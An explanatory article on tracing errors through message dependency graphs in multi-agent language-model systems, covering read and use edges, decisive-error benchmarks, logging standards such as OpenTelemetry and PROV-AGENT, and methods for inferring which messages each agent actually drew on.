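# Tracing error propagation through message dependency graphs in multi-agent AI systems

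## What a message dependency graph records

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a large language model, that divide a task and coordinate by sending each other messages in ordinary language. One agent may plan the work while others search the web, write code or check results. When the system returns a wrong answer, the original mistake can be many messages back, and several agents may have repeated, reworded or built on it since. A message dependency graph has a node for each recorded event in the run and a link wherever one event fed into another, so an investigator can start at the wrong answer and follow the links back towards the original mistake.

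A log lists events in the order they occurred, but the entry just before a bad message is often not what that message was based on. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical run in which one agent retrieves outdated data at step 2, and agents at steps 6, 9 and 13 process it correctly, given what they received. At step 18, an agent combining the results is the first to notice that the old data contradict newer data. An investigator who works back through the log and stops at the first visible problem will blame step 18 instead of step 2.

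Real runs have a similar lag. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in two hand-built systems, the decisive mistakes were heavily concentrated in the early steps, where a central orchestrator agent plans the task and assigns the work. These mistakes may have no visible effect until much later. Mistakes in the middle or late part of a run more often leave a plain contradiction or a failed command nearby in the log, so they need less tracing.

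### A run in six steps

Suppose a user asks a system how many people visited a museum last year, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | What happens | Draws on | Part in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A database query returns a correct table: 1.2 million visitors | – | none |
| 2 | A research agent misreads the table and reports 12 million | 1 | origin |
| 3 | An analyst works out visitors per day from 12 million | 2 | carrier |
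| 4 | A second analyst works out ticket income from 12 million | 2 | carrier |
| 5 | An editor sees both analyses give 12 million and writes "confirmed by two analyses" | 3, 4 | amplifier |
| 6 | The final answer gives the user 12 million as a confirmed figure | 5 | symptom |

Each row is a *step*, a single recorded event that may be a message, a tool call, a tool result or an agent's decision. The full ordered record of steps is the run's *trajectory*.

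A *read edge* links an earlier step to a later one if the agent that produced the later step had the earlier one in its input. A *use edge* links them only if the later step drew on the earlier one. The museum run has six use edges: 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–5 and 5–6. Every use edge is also a read edge, since an agent cannot draw on a message it never received, but agents receive many messages they don't use. If the software gave every agent the whole conversation so far, with the two analysts working at the same time, the run would have fourteen read edges and still only six use edges. In a group chat of a hundred messages, read edges would lead from the final answer back to every earlier message, so they would not help narrow down the source of an error.

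A *dependency graph* joins the steps of a run with read edges, use edges or both, depending on the published system. Zhang, You and colleagues draw an edge only where the later output cited or relied on the earlier one. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) also joins consecutive actions by the same agent, and joins the sending of a message to its receipt, whether or not the receiver used it. Two graphs of the same run can therefore look quite different. A *handoff* is a source step and the later step that receives its output, examined as a pair.

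The last column of the table sorts the steps by what they did to the error. The *origin* is the step where an error first enters the run. A *carrier* passes on an inherited error without making it worse, as both analysts did when they calculated correctly from a wrong number. An *amplifier* makes an inherited error more severe, more widely spread or more confidently held. The editor amplified the error without changing the number, because the word "confirmed" gave the user a reason to stop doubting it. The two analyses shared a source, so they did not confirm each other. The *symptom* is the step where the failure becomes visible. If the editor had gone back to the source table and written 1.2 million, step 5 would have been a *repair*, a step that corrects an inherited error.

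An investigator can follow the edges in either direction. A *backward trace* starts from a symptom and collects every step it drew on, directly or indirectly. From step 6, this includes all five earlier steps. A *forward trace* starts from a suspect step and collects every step that drew on it, directly or indirectly. From step 2, this includes steps 3 to 6. To test a suspicion, the investigator can do a *counterfactual rerun*, which means replacing one step with a corrected version, running the rest again and checking whether the outcome changes.

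The backward trace from step 6 includes step 1, even though step 1 contains no error. Judged by position alone, step 1 is the most likely origin of the error, because it is the earliest step and the only one with no source of its own. The edges don't show that step 1 is correct, so someone has to compare the 1.2 million in the table with what the research agent wrote.

That comparison separates two kinds of error that look identical in the graph. Information is *corrupted* if the source is wrong, even when the receiver uses it faithfully, and *misread* if the source is right but the receiver gets it wrong. Step 2 misread a correct table, and steps 3 and 4 then received corrupted information. If the table itself had listed 12 million, the six use edges would be the same, but the error would have originated at step 1. Fixing it would then require a better database rather than a more careful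 reader.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent misread a correct result. The system had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. Its code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. An investigator who traced the answer back to the code and stopped there would have blamed the code, even though its output was correct.

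### Older work on what depends on what

Computer scientists had studied dependence in networks, programs and databases long before language-model agents existed, and agent tracing borrows from all three.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a "happened before" relation between events in separate processes that exchange messages with noticeable delay. Event A happened before event B if A came earlier in the same process, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have affected the other. The two analysts in the museum run are concurrent, although any log has to list one of them first. Lamport also showed how to number all the events in a single sequence that respects the relation, but many such sequences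 fit the same run. The events determine only the partial order that "happened before" gives them.

This shows that step 4 cannot have inherited the error from step 3. It does not establish that any earlier step caused an error, because Lamport takes "happened before" to mean only that one event *could* have affected another. His rule also treats every earlier event in a process as a possible cause of every later one. That is too broad for a language-model agent, whose earlier output can affect a later one only if the text, or something derived from it, comes back in the agent's input. Read edges therefore give a narrower set of possible causes.

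Program slicing starts from the other end, with a wrong value. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) let a programmer choose a statement and the variables to watch there, then traced backward to find every statement that might have influenced them. Those statements form the slice, a smaller program with the same behaviour at that point. Weiser also reported experimental evidence that programmers use such slices when they debug. His algorithm needs to know which variables each statement refers to and which it may change, and it assumes that any of the former can influence any of the latter. The slice can therefore include statements that have no effect, such as one that reads a variable and writes the same value back. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to decide whether two pieces of code compute the same function.

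Treating every read edge as a use edge makes the same cautious assumption about agents. The assumption is hard to improve on because agents' messages often don't show what they depend on. A program's text usually states which variables a statement refers to, whereas a message that begins "given the figures above" may depend on any of several earlier messages or on none of them. Guo and colleagues point out that many dependencies between agents are implicit in the language, so an investigator has to infer them from context.

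Weiser's treatment of branches also applies to message graphs. In a statement such as "if X is less than 1, set Z to 1, otherwise to 2", the value of Z depends on the test, so the slice must include the test even though it changes no variable. Similarly, when an orchestrator sends a question to the wrong specialist, the answer depends on that choice, even though the orchestrator may have asserted nothing false and no wrong figure can be traced back to it. A graph that links only statements of fact will miss the planning and routing mistakes that Chen and colleagues often found in hand-built systems.

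*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance, or origin, for a database query result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the existence of a result, and where-provenance is the location from which a value was extracted. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel website's query for agencies that sell boat tours, with their phone numbers. BayTours appears in the result because of its entry in the list of agencies together with either of its two boat tours. Each combination is a "witness", a set of records sufficient to put BayTours in the result. Where-provenance concerns single values. The name "HarborCruz" in the output, for example, is copied from one particular cell.

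Both ideas capture information that a plain edge omits. In the editor's sentence at step 5, the figure of 12 million has two witnesses, because either analysis would have sufficed, while the phrase "confirmed by two analyses" needed both. The edges 3–5 and 4–5 are the same in each case, and they do not record that the two analyses share a source one step further back. Where-provenance would trace the 12 million in the final answer back to step 2 and no further, since no cell of the table contains it. This method works in databases because a copied value equals its source. Agents round, paraphrase, convert units and merge findings, so a broken chain of copies may result from a faithful summary as easily as from an error.

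The two remaining ancestors are formats for keeping records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, created a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV, published in April 2013 according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, covers entities (the things produced), the activities that create and use them, derivations of one entity from another, and agents who bear responsibility. It distinguishes an activity using an entity from one entity being derived from another, which is close to the difference between a read edge and a use edge. Investigators can record a derivation in PROV, but PROV does not help them discover one or judge whether it was sound.

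Request tracing grew out of large internet services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described Google's system for following a request through software that could span thousands of machines. Each unit of work carries its own identifier and that of the unit that called it, so the records form a tree of calls with their timings. Agent developers can use this method almost unchanged, but it suits a different kind of failure. Wang observes that messages between agents carry meaning, whereas a conventional trace records request metadata. A trace of the museum run in this style would show no problem, because every call returned on time and without an error code.

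### The decisive error

Research on finding such errors has largely used one benchmark, Who&When. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are real-world questions from two existing test sets. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, whose failed runs last up to 130 steps. Each method is given the question and the log of the failed run, and must identify the responsible agent and the step of the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

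Formally, let Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t of a failed run τ. Replacing the mistake with a correct action, keeping everything before t unchanged and adjusting the later steps to fit, gives a new run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if Z(τ(i,t)) = 0. If several mistakes are decisive, the target is the earliest one.

In the museum run, correcting step 2 fixes the answer because both analyses then start from 1.2 million. Correcting step 3 alone may not, since the other analyst still starts from 12 million. The editor could also have fixed the answer by checking the table at step 5, as could a last check at step 6. If failing to check counts as a mistake, steps 2, 5 and 6 all pass the test. The rule keeps the step where the error began and leaves out the step that amplified it.

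In Zhang and colleagues' definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which leaves open whether the adjustment also fixes later mistakes that step t did not cause. If it does, almost any early mistake becomes decisive. If it does not, a run with two independent fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other in place.

The labels depend on human judgement. Three experts read the logs and, where a browsing agent was involved, visited the websites to check whether the information was available. This took about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they reached a consensus. Zhang and colleagues also say the annotators chose the most severe of several mistakes, and acknowledge that severity can be subjective.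 Choosing by severity is in tension with the definition, which specifies the earliest mistake.

The formal setting also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, so two analysts working in parallel would have to be recorded one after the other. Each Who&When label gives one agent, one step and a written reason, but no edges, carriers or amplifiers. In *GraphTracer*, Zhang, You and colleagues aim to find both the root cause and the path by which it reached the final output, but the Who&When labels can be used to check only the first node of that path. A method that guessed step 2 would score the same as one that had followed the error through both analyses to the editor's "confirmed".

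## What has to be logged

An investigator cannot tell how the museum error began from a log that keeps only what each agent wrote. For steps 1 and 2, that log would contain a table listing 1.2 million visitors, followed by a research agent's report of 12 million. The agent may have received the table and misread it. The message-passing code may have failed to deliver the table, so the agent made up a figure. Or a summariser between the two steps may have changed 1.2 million to 12 million, and the agent copied it. The log would be the same in all three cases, but the fault would lie with the agent in the first, the message-passing code in the second and the summariser in the third. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the text that the research agent received before it wrote step 2.

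The Who&When logs omit that text. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reviewed the benchmark's failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

### What each field is for

Every step and every message needs its own identifier, because agents often repeat each other's text. In the museum run, both analysts pass on the figure of 12 million. If the editor's input contains that figure without an identifier, the investigator cannot tell which analysis it came from, or whether both arrived. Timestamps don't solve this, because the two analysts work at the same time.

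The log has to record who sent each message so that the investigator knows whose work to examine. It also has to record the recipients, because otherwise any agent that was running at the time might have picked up the error, and a forward trace has to include them all. Even a complete list of recipients shows only that the message was delivered. An agent's software may drop a delivered message when the conversation gets too long, in which case it never reaches the model.

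The log should contain the exact input of each model call, which shows what the model received. Software assembles a new input for each call, usually from the agent's instructions, the task, some earlier messages, retrieved notes and tool results. Without a record of that input, an investigator has to guess every read edge. The record should also list the identifiers of the messages that went into the input. In an example record that Chen and colleagues print, a planning agent's input includes a statement that the team now has information on theme parks and tickets, but does not identify the steps that found it. An investigator would have to match the information to those steps by content.

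The log needs to include both the arguments and the raw result of each tool call. If the research agent had asked the database for the wrong year, the table would contain accurate figures for that year, and the investigator could find the mistake only by checking the arguments. Without the raw result, the investigator can't tell whether the tool returned a wrong figure or the agent misread a correct one.

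Agents that share a memory can overwrite each other's notes. Suppose the research agent saves its visitor figure in a note and corrects it a minute later, at about the same time as an analyst reads the note. If the log records only that the analyst read "the visitor note", a reader can't tell which figure the analyst got. Each write therefore needs a version number and the identifier of the step that made it, and each read needs the number of the version it returned.

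Summaries and cuts are easy to overlook because ordinary code often makes them without any agent deciding to. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edited a file after seeing a clipped view of it, which left out a line that the reference solution changes. The next test failed. The complete file was on disk the whole time, so if the log named only the file, the agent would seem to have overlooked the line. The log has to keep the text as the agent received it and record each summary as a step with its own sources.

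In the same paper, Mehrotra and colleagues ran controlled tests of the effect of missing information. They generated tasks in which each step used known results of earlier steps, then limited how many of those results were still available to the model. In one set of tasks, models answered 11.3% of the affected steps correctly when a needed result was missing. Restoring the result raised accuracy to 100% for all four models tested, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%, which shows that the missing information caused the errors.

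Mehrotra and colleagues also sort errors by cause. A computation error is a wrong answer from correct inputs, a state-supply error occurs when a needed result is unavailable, and a cascade error occurs when a step reuses an earlier wrong result. In the museum run, misreading the table would be a computation error, never receiving it would be a state-supply error, and both analysts made cascade errors. One 64-step run contained 19 errors at steps with missing inputs, 26 cascade errors and no independent computation errors. A log of outputs alone would show 45 wrong numbers without distinguishing their causes. The researchers could sort them because they had built the tasks and knew every dependency and correct answer. Investigators of real runs seldom have that information.

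When an operation is retried, the log must show which attempt a later step received. If a database query returns half a table and then succeeds on the second try, a log that keeps only the successful attempt will show a complete table, even if the agent had already started working with the incomplete one. Each attempt therefore needs its own entry, with a link to the attempt it replaced.

Model and sampling settings matter mainly for reruns. Without them, an investigator who corrects step 2 and gets a different final answer can't tell whether the correction or a change of model caused the difference. The model name in the request may not be precise enough to identify the version that ran. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard names for logged fields, the example request names "gpt-4" and the example response comes from "gpt-4-0613". The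 conventions also include a field for the random seed, but by their description, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely.

### How much a fuller record helps

To measure how much it helps to log inputs, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark with much fuller records than Who&When. They ran three agent systems on public test tasks and, without changing the agents' code, routed every model request through a small program that saved the request and the reply, along with any tool calls it could observe. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed, and the benchmark includes the code and configuration needed to rerun each failure. Two of the systems have several agents. The third, which accounts for 44 of the failures, is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components.

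Three annotators labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each failed run. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and asked a language model to find the same labels. The table gives results for a method in which the model could read every step's output and open the input of any step it chose.

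| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The metadata covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. Using the full record instead of outputs alone raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points (76% in relative terms), or about 29 more runs out of 220. Inputs therefore help considerably, but the model still named the wrong step in seven out of ten failures. *ReCast* (2026), which reused the failures from the two multi-agent systems, counted an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run. A random guess in a run of that length would be right about 4% of the time.

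These figures also come from fairly favourable conditions, because the model was given the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results. Without these, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26%. But the main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of the record.

Early mistakes were still hard to find with full inputs. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Longer records can also make some methods worse. The model found the right step in 17% of cases when it read the run one step at a time and 28% when it read the whole run at once, although reading step by step had worked best in Who&When. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fuller records overfilled the model's context window, the amount of text it can use effectively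 at one time.

TraceElephant also uses a different labeling rule from Who&When. Its decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake doesn't count as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If the museum editor's instructions included checking figures against the source, TraceElephant would label step 5, where the editor failed to check, as decisive, even though the error began at step 2. A method could score well on TraceElephant by finding the amplifier and missing the origin. Applying the rule also requires the agents' instructions, which show whose job it was to check. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when the metadata was missing.

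### PROV-AGENT

TraceElephant stores inputs as text, so the investigator has to work out the links. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records links while the system runs. Its data model extends W3C PROV with concepts from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and outside data.

PROV-AGENT adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, so it can appear in the same graph as people, organisations and ordinary programs. In PROV's terms, tool executions and model invocations are activities, while prompts, responses and the data that tools work on are entities. Links record that an invocation *used* a prompt and a particular model and *generated* a response, which *was attributed to* an agent. A *was informed by* link connects a tool execution to the model invocations it relied on. The graph can also include the machine on which a task ran and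 how much computing power the task used.

Developers capture all this by adding a marker to each tool's code and wrapping the object that calls the model. The marker saves the tool's inputs and outputs, and the wrapper saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Developers need both records. If a tool received the complete museum table but the code that writes the prompt cut off the last rows, the tool's recorded input would still contain those rows, and only the saved prompt would show that the model never saw them.

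Souza and colleagues give five example queries. An investigator can trace a decision back to the first input data, look up the options and reasoning behind a decision, retrieve the prompt and response that led to a surprising decision, or follow a decision's influence on later work. The fifth query starts from a faulty decision and searches backward for the source of the bad data and forward for the results it affected.

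They tried these queries on a workflow that imitates one under development for metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next, a scoring routine rates them, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses which to use. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The evaluation shows that the records can answer the queries, but not how often a query found the true origin of an error.

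The links in this example are read edges, because they record which data the software passed to a tool or model. Each layer's decision is an input to the next layer's decision, and a print can have thousands of layers. A forward trace from a mistake in layer 2 would therefore reach every later layer, even if the agent ignored the earlier decision when it handled layer 3 and those after it. To narrow the trace, someone has to infer the use edges from the message contents.

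### OpenTelemetry

PROV-AGENT is a research system. Developers of commercial software are more likely to start from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its basic record, the span, covers one operation and, as in Dapper, links to the operation that called it. Its conventions for generative AI list the fields a span should have when a program calls a model, runs a tool or starts an agent.

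The conventions are still changing. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the new location. The field details below come from the version published before the move.

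A span for a model call must include the type of operation and the provider. It should also include the requested model, the conversation identifier and any random seed, where available. The conventions recommend recording the temperature, the model that responded and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version.

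Developers must switch on the recording of message contents (instructions, inputs, outputs, tool arguments and tool results), and the conventions say that software "SHOULD NOT capture them by default". According to OpenTelemetry's 2026 guide *Inside the LLM Call*, the default record has only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations.

For the museum run, the default record would list the calls and how long each took, but it would not include either figure, 1.2 million or 12 million. The token count might help a little. If the table takes up 400 tokens and the input to step 2 was only 90, the research agent cannot have received the whole table. An input of 600 tokens would not prove that it had, since the input might have contained other text.

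With content recording on, the conventions require the log to list messages in the order the model received them. This is most of what an investigator needs for read edges, but there are two gaps. First, in the example format, a tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, but an ordinary text message has only a role, such as "user", and its text. If software passes one agent's message to another in that form, the record doesn't identify the step that wrote it. Second, the conventions allow developers to shorten messages in the log. Unless the log marks the cut, an investigator who finds half a table can't tell whether the agent received only that half or the logging software discarded the rest.

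The earlier version of the conventions did not list memory as an operation type. Boyu Wang reports that the current version includes memory operations, planning, whole workflows and calls made through MCP. He also notes that these records appear only if the software produces them.

The fields described here do not record use edges. In *AgentGraph*, Wu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that existing monitoring platforms leave people to reconstruct a run's structure by reading long logs. Their system uses a language model to extract a graph from the log and ties every node and link to the lines that support it. An investigator can check a link against the original text, but the link is still the model's interpretation.

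### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it takes up a lot of space and is often sensitive. Neither OpenTelemetry's conventions nor *PROV-AGENT* quantifies the storage or running time that full capture would add. Suppose a run has 30 model calls, each call adds one message, and the software resends the whole conversation every time. Saving every input in full means storing 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, about 15 times the number of distinct messages. Storing each message once, with an ordered list of message identifiers for each call, avoids most of this duplication. This works only if the software passes messages on unchanged, so any summary or shortened version has to be stored as a new message.

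The privacy problem is harder to avoid, because the fields most useful for tracing are also the most likely to contain personal or confidential information. An agent's input can include a customer's question, a company's private instructions and the contents of a database. If the software resends the conversation, one customer's address may appear in the inputs of every agent that worked on the case. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. The version published before the move still listed a common format for these references as future work.

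TraceElephant limited the sensitive data in its logs by using public test tasks and a browser without personal profiles. Chen and colleagues also filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, then checked each released record by hand. They suggest replacing sensitive text with a redacted version or a hash, a short code computed from the text. A hash of each message would let an investigator confirm that the museum table reached step 2 unchanged, but checking whether the agent misread the table would require the actual figures.

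### Messages outside the log

These records cover only the channels that developers know about. Suppose the second museum analyst never received the research agent's report, but found the figure of 12 million in a file the first analyst had left in an unlogged shared folder. A dependency graph built only from the approved channels would have no edge between the two analysts, and an investigator might mistake the second analyst's figure for a separate error. The investigator could recover the missing message by finding the file, but would also need a record of which agent opened it to add a read edge.

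### Minimum records

The table lists the minimum an investigator needs for each purpose. The rerun row applies to restarting from the middle of a run, with everything before the corrected step unchanged.

| Purpose | Minimum record | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read edges | Identifiers for all steps and messages; senders and recipients; the exact input of each model call, with the identifiers of its sources; tool results as received; versions of memory read and written; summaries, cuts and retries as separate entries | Whether the agent drew on what it received |
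| Use edges | Everything for read edges, plus the full text of each output, all tool arguments and any sources the agent cited | Whether a cited source affected the output, and whether an uncited one did |
| Reruns | Everything for read edges, plus all outputs and tool arguments; the exact model version and sampling settings; agent instructions, tool definitions and program code; the state of memory, files and outside data just before the corrected step | Whether a changed outcome came from the correction or from random variation |

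## Working out which output drew on which message

A complete log records every read edge, but there can be far too many to be useful. Suppose all the agents in a system share one transcript, and a run lasts 50 steps. Each step reads all the earlier ones, so step 50 has 49 incoming read edges, step 49 has 48, and so on down to step 1, which has none. The total is 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. A backward trace from the last step leads directly to all 49 others, so the investigator learns nothing from it that wasn't already clear from the order of the log.

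Suppose that each step actually drew on at most two earlier ones. Step 1 has no source, step 2 has at most one, and the other 48 steps have at most two each. That gives at most 1 + 96 = 97 use edges, or about 8% of the read edges. A full backward trace could still reach every step, for example if each step used the one before it. But the investigator can now start with the steps closest to the failure, of which there are at most 2 within one link, 6 within two and 14 within three.

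Those 97 edges are hard to find among the 1,225. A false edge makes the investigator check a step that played no part, while a missing edge can hide the origin. In the museum run, losing the edge from step 5 to step 6 would end the trace at the final answer. Losing the edge from step 3 to step 5 would do less harm, since the trace would still reach the research agent's mistake through the second analyst.

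There are five main ways to find use edges.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Text of tool results and later tool calls | Links between steps that share a distinctive string | Misses anything reworded or recalculated |
| Reconstruction from a log | Tool calls and results in order | A graph of firm and tentative links | Links steps that merely share a common term |
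| Declared sources | Agents that report their work as they go | Links to the steps an agent names | Includes sources that had no effect, or omits ones that did |
| Later judgement by a model | Text of both steps, ideally with the later step's input | A yes, a no or a probability for each pair | Mistakes similarity for use |
| Removing a source | The saved input and the same model | The change in output without that source | Overlooks a source that another one duplicates |

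### Exact matching

Some strings are so distinctive that an agent is unlikely to have produced them without seeing them first. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, use such strings to link the records of agents that operate a computer. Their program looks for web addresses, file paths, file names, hashes and UUIDs (long software-generated identifiers) that appear in a tool's output and again in the arguments of a later tool call. If the match is unique, the program adds a "feeds" edge. Wang and colleagues say this edge records "lexical reuse rather than semantic causality", meaning that the string reappeared but the agent may not have relied on anything else in that output.

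This method would find little in the museum run. The first analyst divides 12 million by 365 and reports about 32,877 visitors per day, which shares no string with the source. The editor's "12 million" could have come from either analysis, so even a program that matched numbers would reject it because the match isn't unique.

False edges are rarer but possible. If a user's request includes a file path and a directory listing repeats it, an agent that opens the file may have taken the path from the request. A program that compares tool calls only with tool outputs would draw the edge from the listing.

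Wang and colleagues tested whether their graph helps an agent find information in its own past runs. A language model wrote 2,000 questions about 1,207 runs, and the system had to return every passage needed for an answer within 2,048 tokens. Ranking by text alone succeeded for 72.8% of questions, and adding the graph raised this to 77.3%. The gain was largest for questions that needed separate facts from several events, where success rose from 50% to 62%. Removing either the feeds edges or the edges that join each tool call to its own arguments and results eliminated the gain. The matches therefore help show which records belong together, although the test did not check whether any particular edge was a use edge.

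### Reconstruction from a log

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) starts with exact matches and then adds weaker evidence. The system works from an ordinary log of tool calls, so developers don't have to change the agents' software. From each tool response, it extracts items such as files or returned values, along with the keys that identify them. It links an item produced by call *j* to a later call *i* if at least one of the item's keys is among the references in the arguments of *i*.

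The system then looks for looser similarities, such as shared values, search terms or column names, and stores these as candidate links. A language model receives the draft graph with the candidates and proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. It keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so an investigator can follow the strongest links first.

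These checks rule out impossible edges, but other false edges can still pass. In the museum run, an edge from the first analyst to the second would meet all three conditions, because both steps exist, the log lists the first before the second, and both concern 12 million visitors. Only the second analyst's saved input would show that it did not include the first analyst's work.

In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues reconstruct a physics calculation. Several tool calls supply the quantities for one intermediate constant, which two later calculations reuse. The log lists these calls in a single sequence, so a reader could easily miss this structure. To measure accuracy, the researchers hand-labelled 234 true edges in 10 runs. They call their preliminary results promising but have not published accuracy figures.

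### Declared sources

Agents can also report their work as they go. *BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain research in which a lead agent assigns work to specialists, including a librarian, an engineer and a writer. After each subtask, the agent reports what it produced to a tool called Graph of Trace. The tool turns the report into a node with a description, references to any files and the identifiers of its parent steps, then infers dependency edges. Agents can add nodes but not change old ones, and the tool rejects loops and references to steps that don't exist.

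*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the tool with a single research agent. The agent reported its finished subtasks, and a separate monitor model decided which earlier steps each one depended on. This kept dependency tracking out of the research agent's context, but the edges were the monitor's inferences rather than the agent's own declarations.

Five experts used the system to reproduce published research in seven cases and judged 120 of 125 edges (96%) to be correct. The task was easier than linking individual messages because each node stood for a whole subtask, such as preparing a dataset, and some graphs had only five or six nodes. A backward trace through such a graph can identify the subtask that went wrong, but the investigator still has to find the mistake inside it.

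The monitor sometimes failed to connect an experiment to the final report, in which case a backward trace from the report would never reach a mistake in that experiment. In long runs, it sometimes linked a new line of work to the last step of the previous one, although the two were independent. An investigator who followed that edge would search the wrong branch. If the 125 edges include only those the monitor drew, the 96% figure does not account for missing edges.

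### Whether to trust an agent's account of its sources

An investigator can immediately reject a declared edge if the agent cites a message that was not in its input, because every use edge is also a read edge. This check doesn't catch messages that the agent received and cited but did not use, or messages that it used without citing. Both problems affect any method that relies on citations, including GraphTracer.

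*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. If the research agent in the museum run had taken the figure of 1.2 million from its training rather than from the table, but still cited the table, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

In fact, the research agent used the table but misread it, so a citation of the table would be faithful, because the agent relied on it, but incorrect, because the table does not support the claim. An investigator needs this edge in the graph because comparing the claim with the table exposes the error. Software that deleted every citation whose source did not support the claim would remove that edge.

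*How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful. Its method, activation patching, changes values inside the model to find which components influence the model's citations. Developers can't access those values when they use a model through a company's online service.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models use the authorities they cite, mainly by looking for changes in their answers. They gave seven open-weight models legal questions and told them to name the authority behind each verdict. They then changed the authority in the question but kept the facts the same. In one experiment, the models judged whether a set of facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, or Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models nearly always named the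 article they were asked about, but switching the article changed the verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model.

An unchanged verdict may be right, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Questions about contracts are a cleaner test. For each model, there were 12 contracts where changing the clause in question also changed the correct answer. A model that always answered correctly would have changed its answer for all 12, but the six models tested did so in only 50% to 67% of cases.

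These samples are small, and the models named an authority partly because the prompt required it. The models were also answering legal questions, not passing messages to other agents. Still, the results are a good reason to treat a declared source as a candidate that needs checking.

Even a faithful citation may be too broad. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably identified the relevant document but were much worse at locating the exact passage. If a research agent's message contains ten figures and one is wrong, citing the whole message doesn't show whether the next agent used the wrong figure.

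### Later judgement by a model

If the agents did not report their sources, an investigator can give a language model two steps and ask whether the later one drew on the earlier one. The model can answer yes or no, or give a probability, as in BLADE. This method can detect paraphrases and calculations that exact matching misses. For example, a capable model should identify that 32,877 visitors per day could have been calculated from 12 million visitors per year.

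However, the judge can usually establish only that the later text *could* have come from the earlier one. The two analysts' messages are similar because both used the research agent's figure. A judge that saw only these messages might wrongly mark one as a copy of the other. Giving it the later step's saved input would prevent this mistake, but that input would not show which message an agent used if it received two with the same content.

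The number of comparisons is another problem, since judging every pair in the 50-step run would take 1,225. Giving the model the whole log at once would take a single call, but Wu and colleagues say this does not scale. They instead find likely pairs with methods that need less computation and use the model only for ambiguous ones. Gao and colleagues report a similar problem with length in Graph of Trace, where they attribute the monitor's wrongly attached branches to the long context.

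### Removing a source

An investigator can test a suspected use edge by removing the earlier message from the later agent's saved input and regenerating the later step. This test is narrower than a counterfactual rerun because it regenerates only that step.

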